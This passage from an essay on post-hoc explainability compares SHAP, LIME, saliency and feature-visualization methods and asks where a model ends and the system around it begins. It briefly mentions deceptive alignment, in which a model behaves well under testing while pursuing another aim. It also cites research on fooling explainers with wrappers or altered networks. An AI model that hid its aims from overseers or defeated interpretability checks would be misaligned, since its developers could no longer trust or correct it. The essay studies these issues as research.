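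Describing steps takes something other than a list of scores. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat a computation as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule that fixes the value of each one from the values of others. We can intervene on such a model by holding a variable at some value and running the rest. The first lender's system has two variables between input and output, the model's decision $M$ and a check $D$ for whether the records agree:

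$$M = A, \qquad D = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A = C\\ 0 & \text{if } A \neq C\end{cases}, \qquad Y = \begin{cases}M & \text{if } D = 1\\ B & \text{if } D = 0\end{cases}$$

The competitor's model has one intermediate variable, the total $T = A + B + C$, and refuses if $T \geq 2$. Both programs refuse the applicant $(1,0,1)$. If an engineer forces $D$ to 0 in the first program, it accepts her, because it now decides by $B$. The second program has no $D$ to force. Because of this difference, the first lender can stop renting from ever deciding a case by deleting one line of code, but its competitor would probably have to retrain its model.

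The same idea gives a test of whether a network carries out a proposed computation. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the simple program that someone proposes as its explanation, and $i$ an intervention on the network. Then

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into the program's. The equation says that intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the program. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four inputs, eight hidden units and one output. It carries out a small logic circuit, one step of which checks whether the first two inputs match. No single unit holds the result of that check. It corresponds to whether two of the hidden units have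 equal values, so someone who inspected the units one by one would miss it.

Even full access to a network may not settle which computation it carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned exclusive-or, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested only two candidate algorithms on it. Both fitted the network perfectly when they intervened on it, and each fitted in more than one place.

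Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, wrote that infinitely many explanations can fit a decision but only one truly matches the process behind it. This is easy to accept for the consistency rule, because the engineer can point to the line of code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a learned network also has a unique ideal explanation, given in terms of its internal structure. If they are right, the results from Méloux and colleagues mean that the usual tests are too weak to identify that explanation. Otherwise, it is less clear what counts as the network's computation.

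Some disagreements about computations come from describing them at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition can have circuits that look different and still share one abstract algorithm. Anyone explaining a computation therefore also has to say how much detail they want. Testing a network's internals is still worthwhile, because it can rule out algorithms that no amount of querying could.

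### The two goals restated

In this case, "the model copies $A$" is true of the model but false of the system. It would satisfy people who want post-hoc interpretation to explain the model's computation, but people who want it to explain any system that contains the model would need something like "if the two records agree, the system follows them, and otherwise it refuses renters".

The best argument for explaining the model's computation is that the model is the part nobody understands. The engineer can state her rule more clearly than any explainer could. Running SHAP on the whole system mixes her rule with what the model learned, and nobody could tell from scores of $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ that the learned part uses only $A$. An explanation of the model also stays true if the lender changes the rule or puts the model into another product.

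Knowing the steps may also help people predict what a model will do in untested situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Such a model could give the same outputs as a trustworthy one in every test its developers run. The paper acknowledges that current methods for studying a model's internals may not be good enough to catch the problem either.

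The best case for explaining the system starts from Arditi's point that people deal only with systems. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) accordingly treats explanations as accounts of an AI system's predictions, decisions or actions. For the renter $(0,1,1)$, the bureau reports a default that the lender's own records don't show. The system refuses her, although the model would have accepted her. Even a perfect explanation of the model would contain no reason for her refusal, because the model didn't cause it.

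Ayonrinde and Jaburi define their field to cover only models, but they concede that "only systems behave". They expect explanations of a model to fall short when a system runs it many times and combines the results, or when several AI agents interact. They call the field's focus on models a historical accident and see room for a new field that explains systems.

These cases support different work, and neither refutes the other. A full account of the system's steps would include the model's steps, so in principle the wider goal contains the narrower one. In practice, pursuing the wider goal often explains less, because the easiest way to explain a whole system is to query it from outside, which reveals its function but not its steps.

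### Explaining the data

A credit analyst looking at the same scores might instead ask whether people who have defaulted before, or people who rent, are more likely to default in future. She cannot learn this from the lender's system, since the engineer may have picked renting as a tie-breaker because the field was always filled in. Zednik classed such questions as *why* questions because they concern regularities in the world and whether the system tracks them. His example is a probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days.

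*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value should depend on the question. Scores computed by switching features independently are true to the model, so a feature the model never uses gets zero. Averaging over realistic cases instead makes the scores true to the data, so features that carry the same information share the credit, as $A$ and $C$ did at 0.4 each.

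They tested the first kind on a model that predicted defaults from real loan records. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the scores that were true to the model. This was almost inevitable, because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, so setting a feature to its average changes the prediction by exactly the score those explanations give it.

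In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The scores that were true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes the model had left out. Chen and colleagues also found that such work more often uses another kind of regression, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes. A scientist interested in the genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explainer.

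Researchers often overlook the difference between explaining a model and explaining data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 42% of which drew conclusions about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, then simulated data with known, linear effects. The explanations typically did not match those effects, often getting even the direction wrong, and did worse as the number of features grew.

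Part of the reason is that a SHAP score multiplies a feature's effect by the distance between the feature's value and its average. In the credit score example, each missed payment subtracts 6 points. If the average is one missed payment, an applicant who has missed none gets a SHAP score of $-6 \times (0-1) = +6$ for missed payments. That is correct, because her clean record helped her. But a researcher who took the positive score as evidence that missed payments raise credit scores would have the relationship backwards. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing SHAP scores by the distance from the average reduced the problem but did not solve it.

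Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, is more hopeful that researchers can learn about the world this way. He distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and argues that an imperfect account of the model can still advance science if researchers treat it as approximate and test what it suggests. In practice, this is close to the position of Ragodos and colleagues, who would use explanations to form hypotheses about data but never to confirm them. The credit analyst could treat the 0.4 for past default as a reason to investigate, but she would need records of who repaid their loans to do so.

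## Where the model ends and the added structure begins

The lender's consistency rule was easy to separate from its model because an engineer had written the rule on its own line of code. Most deployed systems are harder to divide. A chatbot's answer depends on its trained weights, a tokenizer that cuts the user's text into tokens, instructions the company adds to every conversation, documents a search engine has fetched, and filters that may block the reply. Anyone who wants to explain only the model has to decide which of these belong to it.

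### Three ways to draw the line

The file that stores the network is the most convenient boundary because anyone who has it can check what is in it, but its contents depend on how the system is packaged. A low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that adjusts a larger network, often comes in a separate file, although it changes the network's calculations much as retraining would. An engineer could also write the lender's bankruptcy rule into the network file as one more unit with hand-picked weights.

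Companies' own labels don't settle where the model ends either. Sun, Parker and colleagues note in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product. They argue that selling a model bundled with filters doesn't make the filters part of the model.

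Defining the model as whatever nobody can follow by reading it would be a poor way to draw the boundary, because hand-written climate code can be unreadable and a formula learned from data can fit on one line. Each successful interpretation would also reduce what counts as the model. A small network that did modular addition, for example, would have stopped being a model when researchers worked out how it worked.

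The remaining option is to separate what a system learned from what people specified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a version of this distinction in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, which describes compound AI systems as containing at least one AI model plus other components that handle data "in ways not learned by the model". A footnote adds that several components may be models, each learned separately. A component can therefore be outside a given model and still have learned its behaviour, as with a second network that checks the first one's answers. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, which doesn't by itself create a compound system because it only refines the model.

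Sun and colleagues draw a similar boundary after reviewing definitions from research papers, laws and technical standards. For present-day neural networks, they define a model as trained parameters plus their architecture, which is the exact arrangement of operations that applies those parameters to an input. People design the architecture, so a strict division between learned and specified parts would leave it out of the model. Including it seems reasonable, though, because parameters without an architecture are a list of numbers that can't compute anything.

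Systems that do the same task can also differ in how much of them is learned. CSET gives the example of a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Its makers could train one network on all the signals, or train a network for each sensor and combine the results. An explanation limited to the learned parts would have to cover how the single network resolves a disagreement between camera and radar, but it would miss that step if a hand-written rule combined the results of separate networks.

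### Moving a constant from the data into the network

Two results from the years when researchers mostly explained image classifiers show how much depends on exactly where we draw the line between the model and the added structure. Both concern saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much it contributes to the output.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that classify handwritten digits identically. The first takes pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second takes the same images after the addition of a constant vector $m$, which in the main experiment was $-1$ for every pixel, so black became $-1$ and white became 0. Kindermans and colleagues didn't retrain the network. They changed only the biases in its first layer, a bias being the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum of inputs.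 For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$,

$$x_2 = x_1 + m, \qquad b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

$$w^\top x_2 + b_2 = w^\top x_1 + w^\top m + b_1 - w^\top m = w^\top x_1 + b_1$$

All later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, and both networks were 98.3% accurate. The gradients with respect to the pixels are also the same, so maps made from plain gradients did not change. Neither did maps from Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which look for the input patterns that excite a network's units.

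Other methods gave different maps for the two networks. One was gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Another was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The third was integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. This method, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

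$$\mathrm{IG}(x; x') = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means that the multiplication is done pixel by pixel.

For example, a single unit might take one white pixel (1) and one black pixel (0) as input, with a weight of 2 on each and no bias. Its output is $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 2$, and gradient times input attributes 2 to the white pixel and 0 to the black pixel. After the shift, the pixels are 0 and $-1$, and the new bias of 4 keeps the output at 2. But gradient times input now attributes 0 to the white pixel and $-2$ to the black pixel.

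Kindermans and colleagues concluded that such methods are unreliable, and proposed that a saliency method should respond to a change in the input only as the model does. To show how someone could abuse the weakness, they chose a shift that made gradient times input return a drawing of a cat for one digit, and limited its size so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not in those from PatternAttribution. That method takes its reference point from how pixels vary together in the data, so a constant shift does not affect it.

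The best reply concerns the baseline. In the shifted coding, zero means white, so a baseline of zeros compares the image with a white page instead of a black one. The $-2$ in the example is then correct, because the second pixel's being black rather than white does lower the output by 2. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objected that it is unfair to shift the data and leave the baseline where it was. When Tan moved both by the same uniform amount, the original map came back. This follows from the algebra. Since $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$,

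$$\mathrm{IG}_{f_2}(x + m;\, x' + m) = \mathrm{IG}_{f_1}(x;\, x')$$

Tan also reported that the map did not come back after a shift that varied across the image. The equation doesn't explain this, because it holds for any constant vector that the biases fully absorb. One possible cause is that the network was convolutional. A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in the image, so it can't absorb a shift that varies by position.

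Kindermans and colleagues had already found that a black baseline works under a uniform shift, because black shifts with the data, but fails when the shift is a checkered pattern. The baseline reply explains these results, but someone still has to choose what to compare an image with. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews later proposals that average over many baselines or weight them by suitability, then defines its own reference point in terms of the model's predicted probabilities instead of pixels.

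Suppose a product takes ordinary images, subtracts 1 from every pixel and passes them to the second network. From raw image to output, this system computes the same function as the first network. If we apply gradient times input to the whole system, we get the first network's map, but if we start just after the subtraction, we get the second network's map. Including one line of hand-written preprocessing therefore changes the explanation, even though what the network learned stays the same. The second network's bias also makes it hard to separate what was learned from what was specified, because training produced $b_1$, the researchers calculated $-w^\top m$, and the network file stores only their sum.

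### Adding the same amount to every logit

There is a similar freedom at the output end. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, took a classifier with logits $f_i(x)$ and added the same function $g(x)$ to all of them:

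$$\tilde{f}_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)$$

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad \nabla \tilde{f}_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradients unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. If $g$ is five times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will look important for every class while having no extra effect on the prediction.

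Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that much saliency research, including Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method of their own from the year before, relied on single logits or their gradients. Feature visualization has the same problem if the chosen unit is a class logit, because adding $g$ can change which image scores highest. The problem also affects a common test of saliency maps, in which researchers delete pixels and measure how much the output changes. For this test, Srinivas and Fleuret recommended measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit.

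They then asked why logit gradients in ordinary networks look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesized that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, training a network to make this implicit model more accurate gave clearer gradients, although classification accuracy fell from 78% to 72% in the version they reported.

The obvious reply is to explain the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, wrote out how the probability of class $c$ responds to an input or internal activation $x$:

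$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}$$

Here $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $p_c\, \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)$ to the gradient of $p_c$, which is zero because the sum is $1 - 1$. Lerma and Lucas also argued that the probabilities are the intended output, because training compares them, not the logits, with the correct labels. They allowed an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from gradients inside the network. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradients of the probabilities are close to zero and the map may show very little.

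Researchers have since found that the choice matters in networks nobody designed to mislead. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, froze an image network and compared two final layers that always gave the same predictions. In a grid of pictures from different classes, 65.7% of the positive score landed on the correct picture with one layer and 11.9% with the other. They got better-localised maps by training the final layer with binary cross-entropy, a loss that scores each class separately and so penalises a shift common to all of them. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, leave the output layer unchanged and subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels anything the two share and shows why the network preferred one class to the other.

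Under the definition from Sun and colleagues, softmax is part of the architecture and belongs to the model. The original classifier and the one with $g$ added then have the same function, and a map that shows $\nabla g$ is misleading. But softmax has no trained parameters, so someone might class it as added structure and end the model at the logits. The two classifiers would then have different functions, and the map would be correct. Including softmax seems right for a classifier trained on its probabilities, but the equations are consistent with either choice.

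### Faults that are not in the weights

The boundary also matters to people who use explanations to find faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the input at test time. Test-time faults include mismatched preprocessing, in which a deployed system prepares its inputs differently from how developers prepared the training data. Someone who fed ordinary images to Kindermans and colleagues' second network would create this fault.

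Adebayo and colleagues tested whether feature attributions would reveal examples of each kind. They first trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. The attribution maps did highlight the background, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a lenient reference map, where 1 means identical. Against a stricter reference that assigned all the attribution to the background, no method scored above 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

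The methods did worse on the other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, several methods that alter the backward pass, including Guided Backprop, produced nearly the same maps as before. For faults at test time, they reported experiments with images from outside the training domain, but not with mismatched preprocessing. Maps for pictures of clothing often looked similar whether or not the network had been trained on clothing, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently in the two cases.

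They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate how ready a dog breed classifier was for sale, from 1 to 5. Participants mostly relied on whether the predicted breed was right and paid little attention to the maps. Those who saw maps from integrated gradients gave a median rating of 3 to both the normal classifier and one that relied on backgrounds.

A preprocessing mismatch would probably be even harder to detect with an explainer that starts at the network's input. The weights haven't changed since training, and the explainer could describe perfectly what the network does with the wrong numbers without showing that they are wrong. An engineer could find the fault more easily by running one raw image through both versions of the preprocessing and comparing the results.

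### Trying the boundaries on a language model

The table applies the three boundaries to parts of a typical chatbot.

| Component | Learned or specified? | In the network file? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary from data, procedure specified | Usually not | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts router | Learned | Yes | No |
| Keyword filter | Specified | No | Yes |
| Trained safety filter | Learned separately | Usually not | No |
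| System prompt | Specified | No | Yes, though its effect is not |
| Retrieval database | Stored data | No | Usually |

Before training a network, developers commonly build the tokenizer's vocabulary by counting which strings of characters occur together in a large body of text. The vocabulary therefore comes from data, but anyone can read it as a list. Replacing the tokenizer would make the network's weights useless, because they were trained to work with the particular entries in that list. Sun and colleagues count trained parts as one model when the parts produce a single result together and can't produce it alone. By that reasoning the tokenizer is part of the model, although they don't discuss tokenizers. An explanation that leaves out the tokenizer can miss the cause of an error. For example, a model may miscount the letters in a word partly because the network received the word as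 two or three pieces rather than as separate letters.

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small trained layer called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Sun and colleagues treat the router and all the sub-networks as one model. But a company can put a router in front of several complete models, for example to send easy questions to a cheaper one. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) classes request dispatching as deterministic logic that developers write around their models. The two routers do similar jobs, and a router's position in a diagram doesn't show whether it was learned, so we have to find out how it was made.

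A safety filter might be a list of banned words or a trained classifier, and a classifier needs explaining as much as the chatbot does. Developers can also train the chatbot itself to refuse, instead of using a separate filter. CSET gives several examples of functions that moved into a model this way. For example, people used to prompt language models to reason step by step, and this practice led to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to do it. An account of where the model ends may therefore not hold for the next version of a product.

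A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's messages. It has no trained parameters, so it falls outside the model, but it can change the output as much as retraining might. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of a companion app called AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the language model they had licensed could already write sexual content. The court put more weight on their changes to the system prompt, the safety settings and the app's design. Both sides could have been right about the facts, because the model supplied the ability and the prompt helped make the app use it routinely. The simplest solution for an explainer is to treat the prompt as part of the model's input, so that it can receive credit for the output like any other text.

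Retrieval similarly adds documents to the input. Sun and colleagues place the database outside the model because it holds data instead of trained parameters, and they leave open whether it always belongs to the system. They also say that a component that only retrieves data isn't a model. This is true of keyword search, but many retrievers use a trained network to judge which documents are relevant, and that network is a model by Sun and colleagues' definition.

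### Which boundary to use

The boundary between what is learned and what is specified handles these cases best, if applied to each component separately. It needs two amendments. An architecture belongs with the weights that depend on it, and a separately trained component counts as another model. The boundary is mainly useful for showing where post-hoc interpretation is needed, since people can usually read the specified components directly.

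This boundary doesn't establish which component caused an outcome, as AlienChat shows, or who should answer for it. It also doesn't specify where an explanation starts and ends, so anyone who publishes a saliency map should state whether the input is the raw or normalised image, what the baseline is, and whether the map explains a logit or a probability.

The other boundaries have narrower uses. An auditor can compare network files to check that the weights she examined are the ones the company deployed. A team can use readability to decide where to spend its time, since a hand-written program full of kludges might need an explainer even though a learned formula with three terms doesn't.

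## The argument that explainers should not be judged on manually added structure

The boundary between what a system learned and what people added to it can also serve as an excuse. Suppose an examiner objects that SHAP's equal scores for the lender's whole system reveal neither what the model learned nor the engineer's consistency rule. A defender of SHAP might answer that nobody needs an explainer to learn about a rule that sits on its own line of code. The full defence has three premises:

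1. People explain models after training because they cannot simply read what the models learned to compute.
2. People can read structure that somebody added by hand.
3. A fair test of a tool is whether it does the job it exists for.

If all three are true, an explainer's failure on manually added structure does not count against it.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but published work supports each premise. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) write in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that explainers are needed because models are complex and proprietary, and that people can often readily understand simpler models such as decision trees. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a 2026 position paper, calls for "purpose-aware evaluation" that suits the task and the people involved. Camburu and colleagues had already complained that researchers validated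 explainers only in simple scenarios.

Jacovi and Goldberg come closest to concluding that explainers should not be judged on manually added structure. They noticed that researchers kept disproving explainers by constructing cases where the explainers fail, and called this trend "unproductive". They objected because they expected every explanation to fail on some input, not because of who wrote the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explainer is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. For example, an explainer might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. On this view, a failure on added structure would lower the explainer's grade for systems that contain such structure, but not its other grades.

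*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. The defence of SHAP has to meet this requirement too. If its defenders could classify a model as "added structure" after seeing a bad result, no result could count against SHAP, so they have to decide beforehand which models are fair tests.

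### Explainers offered for any model

Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME as a way to explain, in the words of their paper's subtitle, "the predictions of any classifier". They wrote that an explainer should treat every model as a black box, even though they knew that some models were already interpretable. This would let developers use the same explainer on classifiers that had not been invented yet and compare very different models using the same kind of explanation.

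An explainer's failures on hand-written models do matter when it is used to compare models. A lender choosing between a neural network and a scorecard written by its staff might run LIME on both. The lender could read the scorecard directly, but a wrong explanation of it would still make the comparison unreliable.

However, Ribeiro and colleagues also gave opacity as a reason for their approach, since many of the most accurate classifiers were not interpretable. So the defender can separate the reason people wanted LIME from the claim that it works on any classifier. One hand-written classifier that LIME describes badly is enough to refute that claim, but someone who uses LIME only on neural networks doesn't need it. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the variants around a case and showing the user that figure with the explanation, a precaution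 that works whoever wrote the classifier.

### Reading what somebody added

People can read added structure only if they have access to it. Slack and colleagues consider a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier for decisions about credit or bail. Customers and regulators can query the classifier but cannot see inside it, so they use explainers to decide whether it is acceptable. Slack and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP can make a biased classifier look harmless when somebody has added a wrapper to hide the bias.

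A defender could say that secrecy is a problem for disclosure laws, not for explainers. That is reasonable advice for a regulator who can demand the code, but it does not help a customer who can't and who uses the explainer as a substitute for reading it. A company that sells such customers an explainer for checking suppliers cannot excuse the explainer's failures by saying that the supplier's own engineers could have read the rule.

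Added structure can also be too large to read. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) points out that rule-based models can grow until their users can't understand them, as happened with the climate models and their kludges. The defender can respond by exempting whatever people can already read, instead of whatever people added. But that would exempt a small decision tree learned from data and not a hand-written program with a million lines, so it would no longer matter who made the structure.

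### A network that imitates the whole system

Suppose another company trains a neural network to copy the lender's system, using the system's past decisions as the correct answers. Nobody writes a consistency rule for the copy. If the copy always gives the same decisions as the original, whatever it does in place of the rule is learned computation, and an explainer's failure on it can't be blamed on manually added structure.

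This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to excuse LIME or Kernel SHAP, because neither can tell the copy from the original. Take a linear model of the kind LIME fits, and let all eight combinations of the three facts count equally. The best fit to the system's decisions is

$$g(A,B,C) = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B + \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

The result is $-0.25$, $0.25$, $0.75$ or $1.25$, depending on how many of the facts are true. The correct decisions are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the linear model is wrong by exactly 0.25 for every applicant. The error is the same for the copy. It would be odd to forgive the error when an engineer wrote the rule but blame LIME for it when a network learned the same function. For explainers of this kind, it makes more sense to ask whether an error of 0.25 matters to the person using the explanation.

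A defender could reply that real copies are imperfect. A network trained only on clean data would never see an applicant whose decision depends on the rule, so it could learn to copy either $A$ or $C$ and still match every decision in its training data. The added rule becomes learned computation only if the training data includes cases where $A$ and $C$ disagree. Engineers often add rules for rare cases, so many copies would probably lack those rules.

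Explainers that look inside a model are different, because a copy can give the right answers by different steps. If the copy counts the three facts, as the competitor's model does, it never compares $A$ with $C$. An explainer that reported no comparison would then be correct about the copy but would have missed the comparison in the original.

An experiment with a small sorting network suggests that such differences arise even when researchers try to prevent them. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented a tool that converts readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. One of their programs sorts a list of numbers. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger. This count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and the program moves the number there.

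They then compressed the network's internal representations into fewer dimensions by training one matrix and leaving the other weights unchanged. The training penalised differences from the original network's final output and from its output at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

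The original stored each number's target place as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right position, but the compressed version seemed to store it as one quantity. Lindner and colleagues concluded that they could no longer treat the original program as an exact description of the compressed network. A company that trained a copy from scratch, rewarding only correct outputs, would have even less reason to expect the copy to follow the original's steps.

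The thought experiment counts against the excuse for explainers of functions, because a perfect copy has the same function as the original. For explainers of computations, we have to find out what computation the copy performs before we can say whether an explanation of it is wrong.

### What a constructed failure proves

People test metal detectors on coins they buried themselves. They do not need a detector to find coins whose positions they already know, but if it misses one, they learn something useful about the detector. The premise that a tool should be tested on its proper job therefore does not rule out tests on things people already understand. It does require the test coins to resemble the coins they hope to find.

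Sharkey and colleagues describe benchmarks built on the same idea, in which researchers compile a program into a network or force a network to learn a known explanation. Lindner and colleagues advise treating results on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". By that standard, failing on a compiled network counts against a method, contrary to what the defender wants to conclude, even though a method that passes might still fail on a language model.

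A single network, however artificial, can refute the claim that an explainer gives true explanations of every network. But most users don't ask for that guarantee. A developer looking for mistakes in her own image classifier wants to know how often the explainer is wrong about classifiers like hers, and a network designed to defeat the explainer gives her no estimate of that.

The guarantee matters more to someone who fears a deliberate or hidden fault. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that catching worst-case outcomes may require testing faithfulness on models that researchers have optimised to show particular alignment failures. An artificial network may be the best test available for this purpose, because researchers cannot wait for enough dangerous models to arise naturally.

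We have to study ordinary networks to learn whether constructed failures predict failures in them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Don't trust your eyes* for feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that feature visualization gives misleading pictures, while the network classifies ordinary photographs almost as before. They admitted that this situation may rarely be plausible, and treated it as a reason to examine an unaltered network.

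### Comparing activations in an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2015, without retraining or otherwise changing it. They chose units in its last layer because each one stands for a known class, such as "cat". A good visualization of the cat unit should contain what the network uses to recognise cats, so feeding the visualization into the network should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

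To test this, they recorded the activations in each layer and compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images excite the same units most and the same units least. They compared photographs with other photographs of the same class, with photographs of different classes, and with visualizations of the same class. Then they rescaled the results for each layer $\ell$:

$$s_\ell = \frac{\rho_\ell^{\text{vis}} - \rho_\ell^{\text{diff}}}{\rho_\ell^{\text{same}} - \rho_\ell^{\text{diff}}}$$

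The three values of $\rho_\ell$ are the average correlations between photographs and visualizations, between photographs of different classes, and between photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means the network responds to a visualization of a cat as it does to a photograph of a cat. A score of 0 means the visualization resembles cat photographs no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does.

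Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they randomly selected 10 of the 1,000 classes, made 10 visualizations for each, and sampled the comparisons. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. The scores were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

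The low scores continued past the earliest layers into layers that earlier research had described as responding to parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not be a serious problem, because those layers respond to edges and textures, and a synthetic picture may reasonably have different textures from a photograph. The higher scores near the end of the network do not prove that it processes synthetic pictures and photographs in the same way, because the search selects pictures that excite the cat unit, so some agreement close to that unit is expected.

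A reviewer asked whether visualizations failed only because they look unlike the photographs used in training. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains no classes from the training data. Except in the last few layers, the network's responses to photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar than its responses to visualizations and photographs. They concluded that an ordinary shift in the data could not explain the result unless visualizations are even further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

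That exception is quite plausible. The check also paired NINCO photographs with each other, so both images came from the same unfamiliar source, whereas the original test compared a photograph with a synthetic picture. Comparing photographs of cats with drawings of cats would have been more informative. If drawings also scored close to 0 in the middle layers, a low score would show that the network processes synthetic pictures and photographs differently, but not that the synthetic pictures misrepresent the unit.

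Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too general for a test of one network, one layer of units and ten classes, and they listed the small number of networks among their limitations. More modestly, they suggested using visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and viewing them alongside real photographs. They also warned that a visualization could pass their test and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

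The result still weakens the defence of explainers, at least for feature visualization. The altered networks had given Geirhos and colleagues the idea that a network might process visualizations and photographs differently, and they found that the unmodified network did so through most of its layers. The failure they constructed therefore helped them find the ordinary one, although it did not predict how severe the ordinary one would be.

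### What the extremes of a function reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when anyone could be certain that a visualization would help. They imagined a perfect version of the method, which finds the inputs that excite a unit least and most. Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation on input $x$, where the activation and every pixel lie between 0 and 1. The user receives

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

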